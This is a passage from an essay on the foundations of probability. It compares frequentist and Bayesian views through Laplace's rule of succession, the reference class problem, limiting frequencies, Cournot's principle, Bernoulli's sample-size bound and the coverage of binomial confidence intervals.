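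The theorem has two limitations. First, it requires a series that could go on forever, so de Finetti didn't get rid of infinity either. Suppose someone draws both balls from a box holding one white and one black, without replacing the first. The two possible orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable, but the colours always differ, which no fixed chance with independent trials could guarantee. Second, exchangeability is a strong assumption. If ten draws from the mystery box alternate strictly between white and black, a player who still assumes exchangeability must treat them like any other five white and five black balls and give the next white a probability of 1/2. Most people would suspect a pattern. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that a reasonable person's initial probabilities may not have this symmetry, but probably would have it on the supposition that the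 process is not deterministic. Von Mises made the absence of patterns part of his definition, whereas de Finetti treated it as a judgement, but in both cases someone has to check it against the record.

### The rule of succession

Suppose someone treats a series of trials as exchangeable and knows so little about them that every chance p between 0 and 1 seems equally probable. After x successes in n trials, the probability of another success can be derived from a simple picture similar to one Bayes used.

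Throw a ball at random onto a line of length 1, and let p be its distance from the left end. Each trial is another ball thrown onto the line, and it counts as a success if it lands to the left of the first. After n trials there are n + 1 balls on the line, with n + 2 gaps between and around them. Someone who knows only the order of the balls, and not the distances between them, must consider the next ball equally likely to land in any of the gaps. The first ball has x others to its left, and therefore x + 1 gaps. So

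$$P(\text{success next}) = \frac{x+1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. To allow for other opinions about p, one can use a prior proportional to p^(a−1)(1−p)^(b−1), where a and b are positive numbers. Statisticians call this a beta distribution, and a = b = 1 makes all values of p equally probable. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, p^x(1−p)^(n−x), and averaging p over the result gives

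$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^{x+a-1}(1-p)^{n-x+b-1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{x+a-1}(1-p)^{n-x+b-1}\,dp} = \frac{x+a}{n+a+b}$$

The prior has the same effect as a successes and b failures observed before the trials began. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. (For small n, this usually brings the estimate closer to the true chance than the raw frequency x/n, unless that chance is near 0 or 1.)

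Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 8/12, or 67%. Someone who has carefully examined the coin and found it well balanced might choose a = b = 500 and would get 507/1010, or 50.2%. After 70,000 heads in 100,000 tosses, the two estimates would be 70.0% and 69.8%. The observed frequency is thus a good guide when n is much larger than a + b, that is, when there are many trials and people know little else. D'Agostini adds that the chance must stay the same throughout. Laplace similarly wrote that if someone changes the coin at every throw, it would be absurd to consider the earlier results.

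Laplace's best-known use of the rule concerns the sunrise. He took history to go back five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, and the sun had risen on each. The rule then gives odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it will rise again tomorrow. D'Agostini (2017), in *More lessons from the six box toy experiment*, thinks people have badly misunderstood this calculation, and quotes the next sentence, in which Laplace warns that the figure is "incomparably greater" for a person who understands what governs the days and seasons and sees that nothing can now interrupt it.

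Laplace also ignored the rule when he had better information. After two white draws from the two-ball urn, the rule gives 3/4, but his answer was 9/10, because the white share of that urn can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. The rule would be equally wrong in the six-box game, which has only six possible white shares.

### Where the 73% comes from

D'Agostini's main example against treating probability as a property of things is the 73% probability of drawing a second white ball, even though none of the boxes has that proportion of white balls. Everyone who does the calculation accepts the figure, whatever they think probability is. The probability was 50% before the first draw, and nothing inside the box has changed since. Someone who comes in late and hasn't heard the result of the first draw will still reasonably answer 50%. D'Agostini tells his audience that the probability is certainly not in the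 box.

He calls the share of white balls in a box its propensity to produce white balls, and treats it as a physical property like mass. For the open box with five white and five black balls, the propensity is known to be 1/2, so the player's belief equals the propensity. For the mystery box, the player has to average over the possible propensities, and the result may not match any of them.

A frequentist can reply that 73% is still a frequency, counted over all games that begin with a white ball. The latecomer's 50% is a frequency too, over all games.

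The reply works, but it leaves the frequentist with a choice. The same second draw belongs to several reference classes, and white has a different frequency in each:

| What the person knows | Games they count | Second ball white |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rules | All games | 50% |
| The first ball was white | Games that begin with white | 73% |
| The first ball was white and came from box 2 | Games that begin with white from box 2 | 40% |

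All three percentages describe how often things happen, regardless of anyone's opinion. But nothing about the draw itself makes one of them *the* probability. A frequentist who answers 73% rather than 50% has already used the information that the first ball was white. That part of D'Agostini's argument is correct. The Bayesian has also used the fact that each box comes up in a sixth of all games. In the six-box game, both do the same calculation with the same information.

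### Choosing a reference class

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it is much harder outside games with known rules. A sixty-year-old smoker who runs marathons might want to know the probability of having a heart attack in the next ten years. There may be good statistics for sixty-year-olds, smokers and runners, with a different frequency in each group, but very few for people who are all three. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but none of these three is narrower than the others.

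D'Agostini prefers to avoid reference classes. If a teacher explains a probability of 1/3 by saying that the event will happen to a third of a reference class, students may expect too much regularity and complain that the probability was wrong when the event doesn't happen in nine attempts (which has a probability of 2.6% if the attempts are independent). He also points out that there may be no suitable class, and wants people to learn to think about individual events in terms of degrees of belief.

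This doesn't solve the problem. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, criticises a similar proposal that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. He argues that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should count. A Bayesian doctor would in principle take account of everything known about the runner, but nobody else fits that whole description, so there is no frequency to use. The doctor has to judge which other patients are similar enough to treat as exchangeable with this one, or assume a model of how age, smoking and exercise combine. A frequentist who fits a model to the same records also makes that judgement when deciding which facts about the patients to include.

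## Whether a limit says anything about a finite run

Even if everyone agrees on the reference class, the trials go on forever, and the frequency has a limit, that limit places no logical constraint on the first hundred trials, or the first million. D'Agostini complains that frequencies settle slowly, but this problem would remain however quickly they settled.

### Any beginning fits any limit

Take an unending series of tosses in which the frequency of heads has the limit p. Now change the results of m tosses, wherever they come in the series. If k(n) was the number of heads in the first n tosses and k′(n) is the new number, the two differ by at most m, so

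$$\left|\frac{k'(n)}{n} - \frac{k(n)}{n}\right| \le \frac{m}{n}$$

Since m stays the same while n grows, m/n shrinks towards zero, and the altered series has the same limit p.

Any finite record can therefore begin a series with any limit. Replacing the first million results of a series with heads does not change its limit, whether that limit is 1/2, 1/10 or 0. For example, if the tosses after the first million heads strictly alternate between heads and tails, the overall frequency of heads falls to 50.05% by the billionth toss. Conversely, someone who somehow knew that the limit was 1/2 could not deduce anything about the first million tosses.

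Von Mises's axiom of randomness doesn't constrain a finite run either, because it too concerns only limits. Adding a million heads to the start of one of his collectives produces another collective, for any reasonable list of selection rules.

In *On Tables of Random Numbers* (1963), Kolmogorov wrote that the idea of a limiting frequency does nothing to justify applying probability theory to real problems, where the number of trials is always finite. He did not oppose the use of frequencies, and Vervoort notes that he had named von Mises as his main source of inspiration when explaining how to apply his 1933 axioms. The 1963 paper defines randomness for a finite table of numbers by requiring frequencies to stay roughly the same under a limited number of simple selection rules.

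Critics of the long-run definition also like to quote Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. The line comes from *A Tract on Monetary Reform* (1923), where he discusses the theory that doubling the quantity of money doubles prices. He thought this was probably true in the long run but of little use to anyone facing the next few years. The remark understates the problem with limits, because prices do adjust within some number of years, whereas no finite number of tosses is enough to fix a limit.

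### A coin that changes too late to matter

In *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, the physicist Appleby imagines a coin that lands heads half the time for the first $10^{10^{100}}$ years of tossing, and with a limiting frequency of 1/4 after that. (Written out, that number of years would have more digits than the observable universe has atoms.) The long-run definition makes the probability of heads 1/4, but anyone who bets on this coin will do so during the first period, and so needs the number 1/2.

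Appleby asks what entitles a frequentist to think that no real coin would behave like that. Suppose someone tosses a coin N times and then rolls a die forever, counting a one as "heads". Nobody would take a frequency of 50% in the tosses as evidence about the rolls. People do take a coin's early tosses as evidence about its later ones, because they assume that its chance of heads stays the same. But the long-run definition doesn't assign a chance of heads to a single toss, so it gives no value that could stay the same from one toss to the next.

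This is only half right, because a frequentist can say that the coin's shape, its weight and the way people toss it stay the same, without mentioning chances. Vervoort builds this into his definition by assigning probability to an experiment that is repeatable under stated conditions. As with his magnetic field, a lasting shift means new conditions, so the coin has a probability of 1/2 under the early conditions and 1/4 under the later ones, and there is no reason to average the two.

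Vervoort's best example comes from fluid mechanics. Physicists have found that a small drop of oil can bounce across a vibrating film of oil so fast that it seems to walk. They can measure the probability that the drop passes through a given region by counting how often it does, but only within narrow ranges of vibration, drop size and viscosity. Outside those ranges, the drop moves erratically or merges with the film. The experimenters took weeks or months, possibly years, to find the right conditions. A newcomer could work on the same apparatus for weeks and reasonably conclude that the drops have no stable probabilities. Vervoort thinks some things really don't have them, such as the number of cars parked in a street, because a new shop may open before anyone has counted for long enough. He calls such figures "quasi-probabilities".

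His definition replaces the limit with a stated precision δ. An event has probability P if its frequency stays between P − δ and P + δ once there are enough trials under the same conditions. This also resolves another of Appleby's examples, in which half of the radium nuclei in our part of an infinite universe decay within 1,600 years, but half of those everywhere else decay within a second. A limit taken over the whole universe would make one second the true half-life. In *Facts, Values and Quanta*, Appleby adds that if the universe turned out to be finite, a definition based on an infinite limit would give no probabilities for observable events, but physicists would keep using their tables of half-lives.

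The problem is the phrase "once there are enough trials". Suppose δ is five percentage points and each run is a thousand tosses of a fair coin. In a million such runs, about 1,400 would end with a frequency outside the range from 45% to 55%. So the frequency in a run of a thousand will very probably be within five points of 1/2, but this is not certain, and longer runs make exceptions rarer without ruling them out.

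A frequentist can treat this "very probably" as another frequency, the share of runs that end inside the range, which is about 99.86%. But in any finite number of runs, the actual share will only very probably be close to 99.86%. Defining that probability as a frequency requires a series of such series, and so on without end. To stop this regress, the frequentist has to say either that the rare exception won't happen or that people shouldn't expect it, and neither statement reports a frequency.

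### Reordered tosses and missing limits

The philosopher Alan Hájek published fifteen arguments in 1997 against identifying probability with actual finite frequencies, and fifteen more in 2009 against the long-run definition, which he calls hypothetical frequentism. Pruss defends a form of frequentism in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments* (2012), but grants that fourteen of the 2009 arguments are strong against the standard version.

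The limit of a frequency depends on the order of the trials. Suppose tosses 1, 3, 5 and so on land heads, and tosses 2, 4, 6 and so on land tails. The frequency of heads has the limit 1/2. Now list the same tosses in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5, 10, 12 and so on, taking one head and then two tails each time. Every toss still appears exactly once, but the limit is now 1/3. Other orders can give any limit from 0 to 1. In a finite run, the overall frequency is the same in any order, so six heads in ten tosses is always 60%.

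For a single coin, the natural order of tosses seems to be their order in time. A natural order is harder to identify for radium nuclei scattered through an infinite universe, where the limit depends on which nuclei one counts first.

Hájek also argues that there may be no limit at all. Suppose a coin lands heads once and tails once, then heads twice and tails twice, then four times each, then eight, and so on. The frequency of heads is 1/2 after each block of tails, but after each block of heads it is 1/1, 3/4, 7/10, 15/22 and so on, approaching 2/3. The frequency therefore swings between about 1/2 and 2/3 forever. Hájek thinks a coin could do this and still be fair. This exact series has probability zero, but so does every other exact series, including whichever one the coin would produce.

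A frequentist might avoid infinite sequences by defining probability as the relative frequency in the actual tosses, a view called finite frequentism. But n tosses allow only multiples of 1/n as probabilities, so a coin tossed once must have a probability of heads of 0 or 1, and a coin tossed an odd number of times cannot be fair. Even a million tosses of a fair coin have only about a 0.08% chance of giving exactly 500,000 heads, so nearly every coin with a long history would count as slightly biased. Its probability of heads would also change with each toss. After seven heads in ten tosses, another head would raise the probability from 70% to 72.7%, whereas most people would say that only the estimate had changed.

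Pruss adds that quantum mechanics predicts irrational probabilities, which no finite frequency can equal. This point is less secure than the others. Surace (2026), in *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles*, argues that rational probabilities are more basic and uses this to argue against hypothetical frequentism. Hájek summed up his view of actual frequencies as "good methodology, bad analysis", meaning that they are the right thing to measure but not what the word "probability" means.

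Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical Frequencies as Approximations*, tries to combine the two positions that Hájek attacks, using a distinction from the philosopher of science John Norton between an approximate description of a real thing and an exact description of an imaginary one. If a ball of radius 1 is stretched into a longer and longer cigar, the ratio of its surface to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, which is an excellent approximation for any long cigar. An infinitely long cigar would be an infinite cylinder. But ordinary cylinders of radius 1 also approach that shape as they get longer, and their ratio approaches 2. The infinite shape therefore has no definite ratio, but 2.36 still describes long cigars just as well.

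Steeger treats limiting frequencies in the same way. The probability of heads in a finite set of tosses is p if p is the limit in some infinite series chosen to represent those tosses and is within a stated tolerance of the actual frequency of heads. Because the series is only a mathematical device, we can choose one that has a limit and keep its order fixed. It then no longer matters that some series have no limit, or that reordering a series can change its limit.

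Which probabilities are acceptable depends heavily on the tolerance. If it is five percentage points, both 1/2 and 0.5001 are acceptable for an ordinary coin, and convention decides between them. But coins land with the same side up as they started about 51% of the time, so with a tolerance of less than one point and around a quarter of a million tosses, one would need a number other than 1/2 for that outcome. Steeger admits that the choice of tolerance is a large subjective element in a theory that is meant to be objective.

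This definition uses only frequencies, so it gives a probability of 1/2 without assuming any chance behind the tosses. It can do this because it describes only runs that have happened. Calling a coin fair means that its observed frequency is within the tolerance of 1/2. If someone tosses a well-made coin a hundred times and gets sixty heads, then with a tolerance of five percentage points, the probability of heads in those tosses was not 1/2. Most people would say instead that a fair coin had an unusual run, since about one in eighteen runs of a hundred fair tosses lands at least ten heads away from fifty.

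Predicting the next run is harder. Steeger treats each run as one trial in a longer series of runs. This leads to the same regress that Vervoort meets, but Steeger accepts it because at every level the theory predicts frequencies that agree with its own probabilities, which makes the circle "virtuous" rather than vicious. Mathematicians likewise keep using arithmetic although it cannot prove its own consistency. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but a person about to toss a coin a thousand times wants a reason to expect roughly 500 heads, and it is not enough that frequentists who expect this are consistent.

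### Tosses that never happen

Hájek's broadest complaint is that the infinite series is imaginary. No coin lasts forever, and the universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could watch infinitely many decay. He also denies that there is any fact about what such a series would look like. Suppose somebody tosses a coin once, gets heads, and destroys it. In a passage that Hubert quotes, Hájek says that anyone who gives a definite answer about how a second toss would have landed misunderstands chance.

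A frequentist needs to know only the limit, not each imaginary result. But a fair coin could land heads forever, so one can say only that the limit would *almost certainly* have been 1/2, which is itself a statement about probability.

Vervoort replies that science is full of harmless statements about what would happen. Textbooks define the electric field at a point by the force that would act on a tiny charge placed there, and nobody objects that the charge is imaginary. Steeger handles the destroyed coin similarly, by asking what would have happened in a large but finite number of tosses.

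De Finetti had already answered this sort of comparison in 1937. If a theory of electric fields were exactly right, it would give the exact force on the charge, and any mismatch would come from applying the theory imperfectly. But a theory of probability that is exactly right still allows every possible frequency in a finite run, because the uncertainty is part of the theory. Hubert, who wants to save frequentism, thinks that de Finetti was correct and that von Mises overlooked this difference.

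Hubert's own solution is to use physics to determine how the missing tosses would have gone. He assumes that the basic laws are deterministic, like Newton's, so the exact state of the universe at its beginning determines how every toss lands. Nobody knows that state, but one can ask what happens in nearly all the possible initial states. Hubert calls this "typical" behaviour. Physicists use the same reasoning to explain why broken glass never reassembles itself. The laws allow it, but hardly any arrangements of the particles lead to it.

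To say "nearly all" of an infinite collection of states, one needs a way of measuring how large a set of them is. Call this measure λ, and let the whole collection have size 1. For N tosses of a fair coin, the law of large numbers then gives

$$\lambda\left(\left|\frac{k(N)}{N} - \frac{1}{2}\right| < \varepsilon\right) > 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 N}$$

With a million tosses and a margin ε of one percentage point, the frequency is within the margin in at least 99% of the possible universes, as measured by λ. The definition of probability still uses a limit, but it now comes with a guarantee of this kind for each finite N, which von Mises's definition lacked.

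The guarantee depends on the choice of λ. In classical physics, λ is usually a kind of volume in the space of all positions and momenta of the particles. Hubert argues that the exact choice doesn't matter much, because any measure that gives size zero to every set of zero volume will agree about what is typical. This is true for infinite series of tosses, where the exceptions have zero volume, but not for finite runs. The starting states that lead to a million heads in a row take up a tiny but nonzero volume, so a measure that puts all of its weight on them meets his condition and makes a million heads in a row typical.

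So we need a reason to prefer ordinary volume or something close to it. The natural reason is that equal volumes of starting states are equally probable, and Hubert comes close to saying this when he calls them intrinsically "equally likely". This probability cannot be a frequency, since there was only one beginning. Hubert wants λ only to distinguish large sets from small ones, not to measure anyone's confidence. But we can't use the calculation as a guide to the next million tosses unless we also expect our own universe to be in the large set.

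### Ruling out the very improbable

Some mathematicians have made this last step an explicit principle, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and economist who wrote in 1843 that an event with an infinitely small probability is physically impossible. The practical form of Cournot's principle is that an event of very small probability, picked out in advance, will not happen.

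Kolmogorov adopted something very close to it in his 1933 book, in a passage that Vervoort reproduces. He gave two rules for connecting an event's probability with experience. If someone repeats the conditions many times, it is "practically certain" that the event's frequency will differ very little from its probability. If the probability is very small, it is practically certain that the event won't happen on a single occasion.

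For independent trials, the first rule follows from the second. A thousand tosses of a fair coin can count as one large trial. By Bernoulli's theorem, the probability that the frequency of heads falls outside the range from 40% to 60% is below one in a billion. Cournot's principle then lets us predict that the frequency will stay within that range. This is a prediction about a finite run, which no limit could give, and it stops the regress at the first step.

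The principle that very improbable events don't happen has to be applied carefully, though. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a one in a million chance of winning. If that counts as small enough, the principle implies that every ticket will lose, but one of them will win. Appleby makes the same point with a hundred tosses of a fair coin. Every possible sequence has the same probability, 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. If very improbable events never happened, no sequence could occur, and one could reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair without tossing it.

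This is why the event has to be picked out in advance. A person might think of "a hundred heads" beforehand, but they usually won't have thought of a particular jumbled sequence of 50 heads and 50 tails until they see it. The restriction works well enough in a planned experiment. It is less clear what to do when someone sees a hundred heads without having thought of it first, since they would surely still be right to suspect the coin.

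Appleby explains the suspicion by looking at the alternatives. Suppose there are only two kinds of roulette wheel, fair ones and trick ones that always stop at 10. A single spin that stops at 11 proves that the wheel is fair, even though a fair wheel has only a 1/37 probability of stopping there, because a trick wheel never does.

The same reasoning works for the hundred tosses. Suppose that before tossing the coin someone gives a probability of one in a million to its having two heads, and otherwise thinks it is fair. A hundred heads have a probability of 1 with a two-headed coin and 1/2¹⁰⁰ with a fair one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of two heads become

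$$\frac{1}{10^6} \times 2^{100} \approx 10^{24} \text{ to } 1$$

Someone could also have rigged the coin to produce exactly the jumbled sequence observed. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and if the one-in-a-million chance of rigging is spread evenly over all of them, each gets 1/(10⁶ × 2¹⁰⁰). A coin rigged to produce the observed sequence makes it 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as a fair coin does, so the two factors cancel and the odds on rigging stay at one in a million. A Bayesian can therefore explain why a hundred heads are suspicious and a jumble is not, without having picked out any outcome in advance. This requires a prior for each rival explanation, and the one-in-a-million figure used here was made up.

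A frequentist can use Cournot's principle without becoming a Bayesian. It doesn't require degrees of belief between 0 and 1, only a willingness to rule out some events, and it fits Neyman's idea of acting as if an interval contains the true value. But the frequentist has to give up the long-run definition, because the principle applies a probability to one particular run of a thousand tosses, and that probability cannot simply mean the share of such runs in some longer series. It is a number in a model, and we can make a firm prediction from it only when it is very close to 0 or 1.

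In the six-box game, for instance, the 73% probability of a second white ball does not rule out either color in a single play. But in 10,000 plays that begin with a white ball, the probability that fewer than 70% produce a second white ball is below one in a trillion. Someone who saw that happen should conclude that the boxes or the drawing were not as described.

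## How many trials a frequency needs before it is a good guide

Cournot's principle supports a firm prediction only when a run is long enough to make a large deviation very improbable. The length needed depends mostly on how accurate the frequency has to be, and high accuracy takes many trials.

### The square-root law

Score each trial 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the average score is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

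$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent trials add up, so the number of successes in n trials has variance np(1−p). Dividing that number by n gives the frequency, and divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Because n is under a square root, each further decimal place costs a hundred times as many trials. For a fair coin:

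| Tosses | Standard error of the frequency | Time at one toss every five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 percentage points | 8 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 14 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 58 days |
| 100,000,000 | 0.005 points | 16 years |

Bayes' theorem doesn't speed this up by itself. In the earlier example of 36 white balls in 100 draws, the standard error was 4.8 percentage points. A Bayesian who began by treating every white share from 0 to 100% as equally probable would get a posterior standard deviation of 4.7 points. The right answer emerges much faster in D'Agostini's six-box game, because only six white shares are possible and the probabilities of the wrong ones shrink exponentially.

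### Bernoulli's 25,550 draws

Jacob Bernoulli found that more observations can always bring more certainty about the true ratio, and he worked out how many draws a given degree of certainty requires. He had thought there might be a limit, so that nobody could ever be more than, say, two-thirds or three-quarters sure of having found the ratio. In *On the Law of Large Numbers* (Bernoulli, 2005), the English translation of his 1713 text, he reports that he had known the answer for twenty years.

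Jacob Bernoulli considered drawing balls with replacement from an urn in which the ratio of white to black is 30 to 20. He calculated that 25,550 draws are enough to make the frequency of white more than a thousand times as likely to fall between 29/50 and 31/50 as outside that range.

Bernoulli arrived at 25,550 draws by comparing the probabilities of neighbouring results. In that many draws, the most probable number of white balls is 15,330, and the lower limit, 29/50 of the draws, is 14,819, which is 511 fewer. Over the last 211 of these steps down to the limit, each result is at least 21/20 times as probable as the next. Since (21/20)²¹¹ is about 29,600, the most probable result is more than 29,000 times as probable as the result at the limit. Below the limit the probabilities fall faster still, so each result between the most probable one and the limit is more than 29,000 times as probable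 as the result 511 places below it. There are 29 times as many results below the limit as between the limit and the most probable result, so the results in between are, taken together, more than 1,000 times as probable as those below. The same argument for the upper limit requires 24,728 draws, so Bernoulli used the larger number.

His arithmetic is correct, but the method is very wasteful. With 25,550 draws, the odds that the frequency falls within the limits are in fact more than ten billion to one. According to Bernoulli's translator, Oscar Sheynin, the statistician Karl Pearson called the estimate crude in 1925 and thought it would ruin anyone who applied it. Later mathematicians brought the number down:

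| Method | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| Bernoulli (1713) | 25,550 |
| Chebyshev's bound for success-or-failure trials (1846) | 12,242 |
| Hoeffding's inequality (1963) | 9,503 |
| Normal approximation | 6,498 |
| Direct calculation | 6,491 |

The normal approximation goes back to Abraham de Moivre, who in 1733 found the bell-shaped curve that the binomial probabilities follow when n is large. Odds of 1000 to 1 correspond to about 3.29 standard errors either way, so n is found by solving 3.29 × √(0.24/n) = 1/50. The last figure comes from Seneta, who summed the exact probabilities by computer and found that 6,491 draws are enough and 6,490 are not. He calls 6,491 the minimum, but 6,450 draws are also enough. The probability rises and falls slightly as n grows because the number of white balls has to be whole.

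Hoeffding's inequality needs more draws than the normal approximation but involves no approximation, and it holds for every p and every n:

$$P\left(\left|\frac{k(n)}{n} - p\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The proof rests on a simple fact about averages: a positive quantity with average A exceeds a number u with probability at most A/u. Take S = k(n) − np, the surplus of successes, and apply the fact to e^(λS) for some positive λ. The average of e^(λS) is a product of n factors, one for each independent trial, and none of them exceeds e^(λ²/8). Hence

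$$P(S \ge n\varepsilon) \le e^{n\lambda^2/8 - \lambda n \varepsilon}$$

Choosing λ = 4ε makes the right-hand side as small as possible, e^(−2nε²), and doubling this bound covers deviations in both directions. Seneta thinks Sergei Bernstein may have been the first to use this exponential method, in 1924.

Raising the odds that a frequency falls within a given margin of the true probability takes far fewer extra draws than narrowing the margin. With a margin of 1/50, Bernoulli needed only 5,708 more draws for each tenfold rise in the odds, and 31,258 draws give odds of 10,000 to 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, each tenfold rise takes about 2,900 more draws. Halving the margin to 1/100 multiplies the total number of draws by four.

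These calculations take p to be 0.6, but someone who knew p would not need to draw. De Moivre dealt with this by assuming the worst case, p = 1/2, where p(1−p) reaches its maximum of 1/4. This raises the requirement only to about 6,770 draws. Bernoulli also had practical uses in mind. In one of his examples, 200 of 300 men of the same age as a man called Titius, and in similar health, died within ten years. Bernoulli concluded "with sufficient confidence" that Titius was twice as likely to die in that time as to survive. The standard error of that frequency is 2.7 percentage points, and he would have needed about 6,000 such men to meet the standard he set for the urn.

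Collecting so many cases takes time, and the chance may change in the meantime. When someone objected to Bernoulli that new diseases keep appearing, he accepted this and replied that people must then make new observations, as they would if somebody changed the contents of an urn they were drawing from. But if the chance changes every few hundred cases, nobody can collect enough cases between changes to estimate it reliably to within a percentage point.

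### Events that have not happened yet

Frequencies are least useful for rare events. Suppose 100 patients take a new drug and none has a severe reaction. The frequency is 0, and so is the standard error estimated from it, √(0 × 1/100). The usual 95% interval therefore runs from 0 to 0, as if the drug were certain never to cause a severe reaction. Yet if one patient in a hundred has a severe reaction, there will be none in about 37% of studies of this size.

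A frequentist can get a sensible upper limit by asking which values of p would make such a clean record surprising. The probability of no reactions in n patients is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the "rule of three". After 100 patients without a reaction, the upper limit is about 3%. The rule assumes that the patients are independent, that each has the same chance of a reaction, and that the researchers fixed the number of patients in advance. It makes no assumption about which values of p are more probable. (An interval that allows for errors of 2.5% in each direction has an upper limit of about 3.7/n.)

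Laplace's rule of succession estimates p as 1/(n+2), or 1/102 here. It requires the same assumptions about the patients, plus the assumption that every value of p was equally probable beforehand. Under these assumptions, p is below 2.92% with a posterior probability of 95%, while the exact form of the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.95%. The two limits have different meanings, but the difference between them is too small to affect a decision about approving the drug.

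The equal prior is hard to believe here. It makes a reaction rate between 90% and 91% as probable as one below 1%, yet nobody would test a drug with the higher rate on people. Suppose similar drugs cause severe reactions in about one patient in 10,000. With a beta prior of a = 1 and b = 9,999, the estimate after the trial is 1/10,100, about a hundredth of Laplace's. A trial of a hundred patients gives very little information about a risk that small, so nearly all of the estimate comes from the earlier drugs.

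For rare events, it is more useful to express the standard error as a fraction of p. That fraction is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of occurrences. Measuring a risk to within about 10% of its value therefore takes around 100 occurrences, which for a risk of one in 10,000 means a million patients.

### Comparing x/n with Laplace's estimate

Laplace's estimate is more sensible than the frequency when nothing has happened yet, but that doesn't make it more accurate in general. One can compare the two by their mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true p over many repetitions. If x is the number of successes, the errors are

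$$\text{for } \frac{x}{n}: \ \frac{p(1-p)}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{for } \frac{x+1}{n+2}: \ \frac{np(1-p) + (1-2p)^2}{(n+2)^2}$$

Laplace's imaginary success and failure pull every estimate towards 1/2. The estimates scatter less as a result, which accounts for the smaller first term. But they are also off-centre unless p really is 1/2, which accounts for the second. With ten trials:

| True p | Error of x/n | Error of (x+1)/(n+2) |
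|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0250 | 0.0174 |
| 30% | 0.0210 | 0.0157 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0107 |
| 1% | 0.0010 | 0.0074 |

Laplace's estimate is more accurate than the frequency when p is between about 14% and 86%, and much less accurate when p is close to 0 or 1. If all values of p are equally common, its average squared error is 1/(6(n+2)), compared with 1/(6n) for the frequency, and no other estimate has a smaller average. So the Bayesian estimate is more accurate on average if the prior is right, though it may be less accurate for a particular p.

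After x successes in n trials, a frequentist who expects the probability of success, p, to be near the middle of its range can estimate it with (x+1)/(n+2) instead of x/n. The errors are smaller there, and using the formula doesn't require believing in priors. The choice matters less as the number of trials grows. With 100 tosses of a fair coin, the mean squared error is 0.0025 for x/n and 0.0024 for (x+1)/(n+2).

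### How often the textbook interval misses

The most popular interval for a proportion, used earlier for the 36 white balls, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the frequency. In theory its coverage approaches 95% as n grows. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001), Brown, Cai and DasGupta calculated the actual coverage for many combinations of n and p and found it erratic and usually too low.

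For a fair coin, the coverage is 95.1% with 17 tosses but 90.4% with 18. It drops because the interval from 5 heads in 17 tosses just reaches 50%, while the interval from 5 heads in 18 falls short. With 17 tosses, the interval contains 50% when there are 5 to 12 heads, but with 18 it does so only for 6 to 12. More tosses don't reliably help, since the coverage is still only 91.9% with 40. A tiny change in p can also matter. With 100 trials, the coverage is 95.2% if p is 0.106 and 91.1% if p is 0.107.

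The worst cases involve rare events. Suppose a factory produces one defective item in 200. With a sample of 591 items the coverage is 94.5%, but with 592 it drops to 79.2%. This happens because samples with a single defect are common, and their interval just reaches the true value of 0.5% with 591 items but just misses it with 592. A sample with no defects always gives the useless interval from 0 to 0.

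Brown and colleagues found that eleven popular textbooks do tell students when to be careful. A typical condition is that np and n(1−p) must both be at least 5. Nobody can check this without knowing p, and it isn't strict enough, since 40 tosses of a fair coin satisfy it easily.

Better intervals have long existed. In 1934 Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson proposed the interval that statisticians call exact. It leaves out a value of p only if, under that value, a count at least as high as the one observed, or one at least as low, has a probability below 2.5%. Its coverage is at least 95% for every n and every p. Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, includes every p within 1.96 standard errors of the frequency, with the standard error calculated from that p instead of from the frequency. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and contains the middle 95% of the posterior from a beta prior with a =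 b = 1/2. Using this prior is like having already seen half a success and half a failure.

| 95% interval | No successes in 10 trials | 3 successes in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0 to 0 | 1.6% to 58.4% |
| Exact | 0 to 30.8% | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| Wilson | 0 to 27.8% | 10.8% to 60.3% |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 21.7% | 9.3% to 60.6% |

Brown and colleagues consider the exact interval wastefully wide unless guaranteed coverage is required. For samples of up to 40 they recommend either Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval, which perform so similarly that the choice is a matter of taste. The coverage of Wilson's interval falls to around 84% when p is about 0.18/n, and the Jeffreys interval has a similar drop. For larger samples they prefer the simpler method of adding two successes and two failures to the data and then using the textbook formula. A companion paper, *Confidence Intervals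 for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002), found that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are also shorter on average than the textbook one unless p is near 0 or 1.

The textbook interval is a bad method by frequentist standards, as statisticians found by calculating its coverage. A Bayesian interval does well in the same test, but so does a frequentist interval that predates most of the controversy.

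### Small samples and related trials

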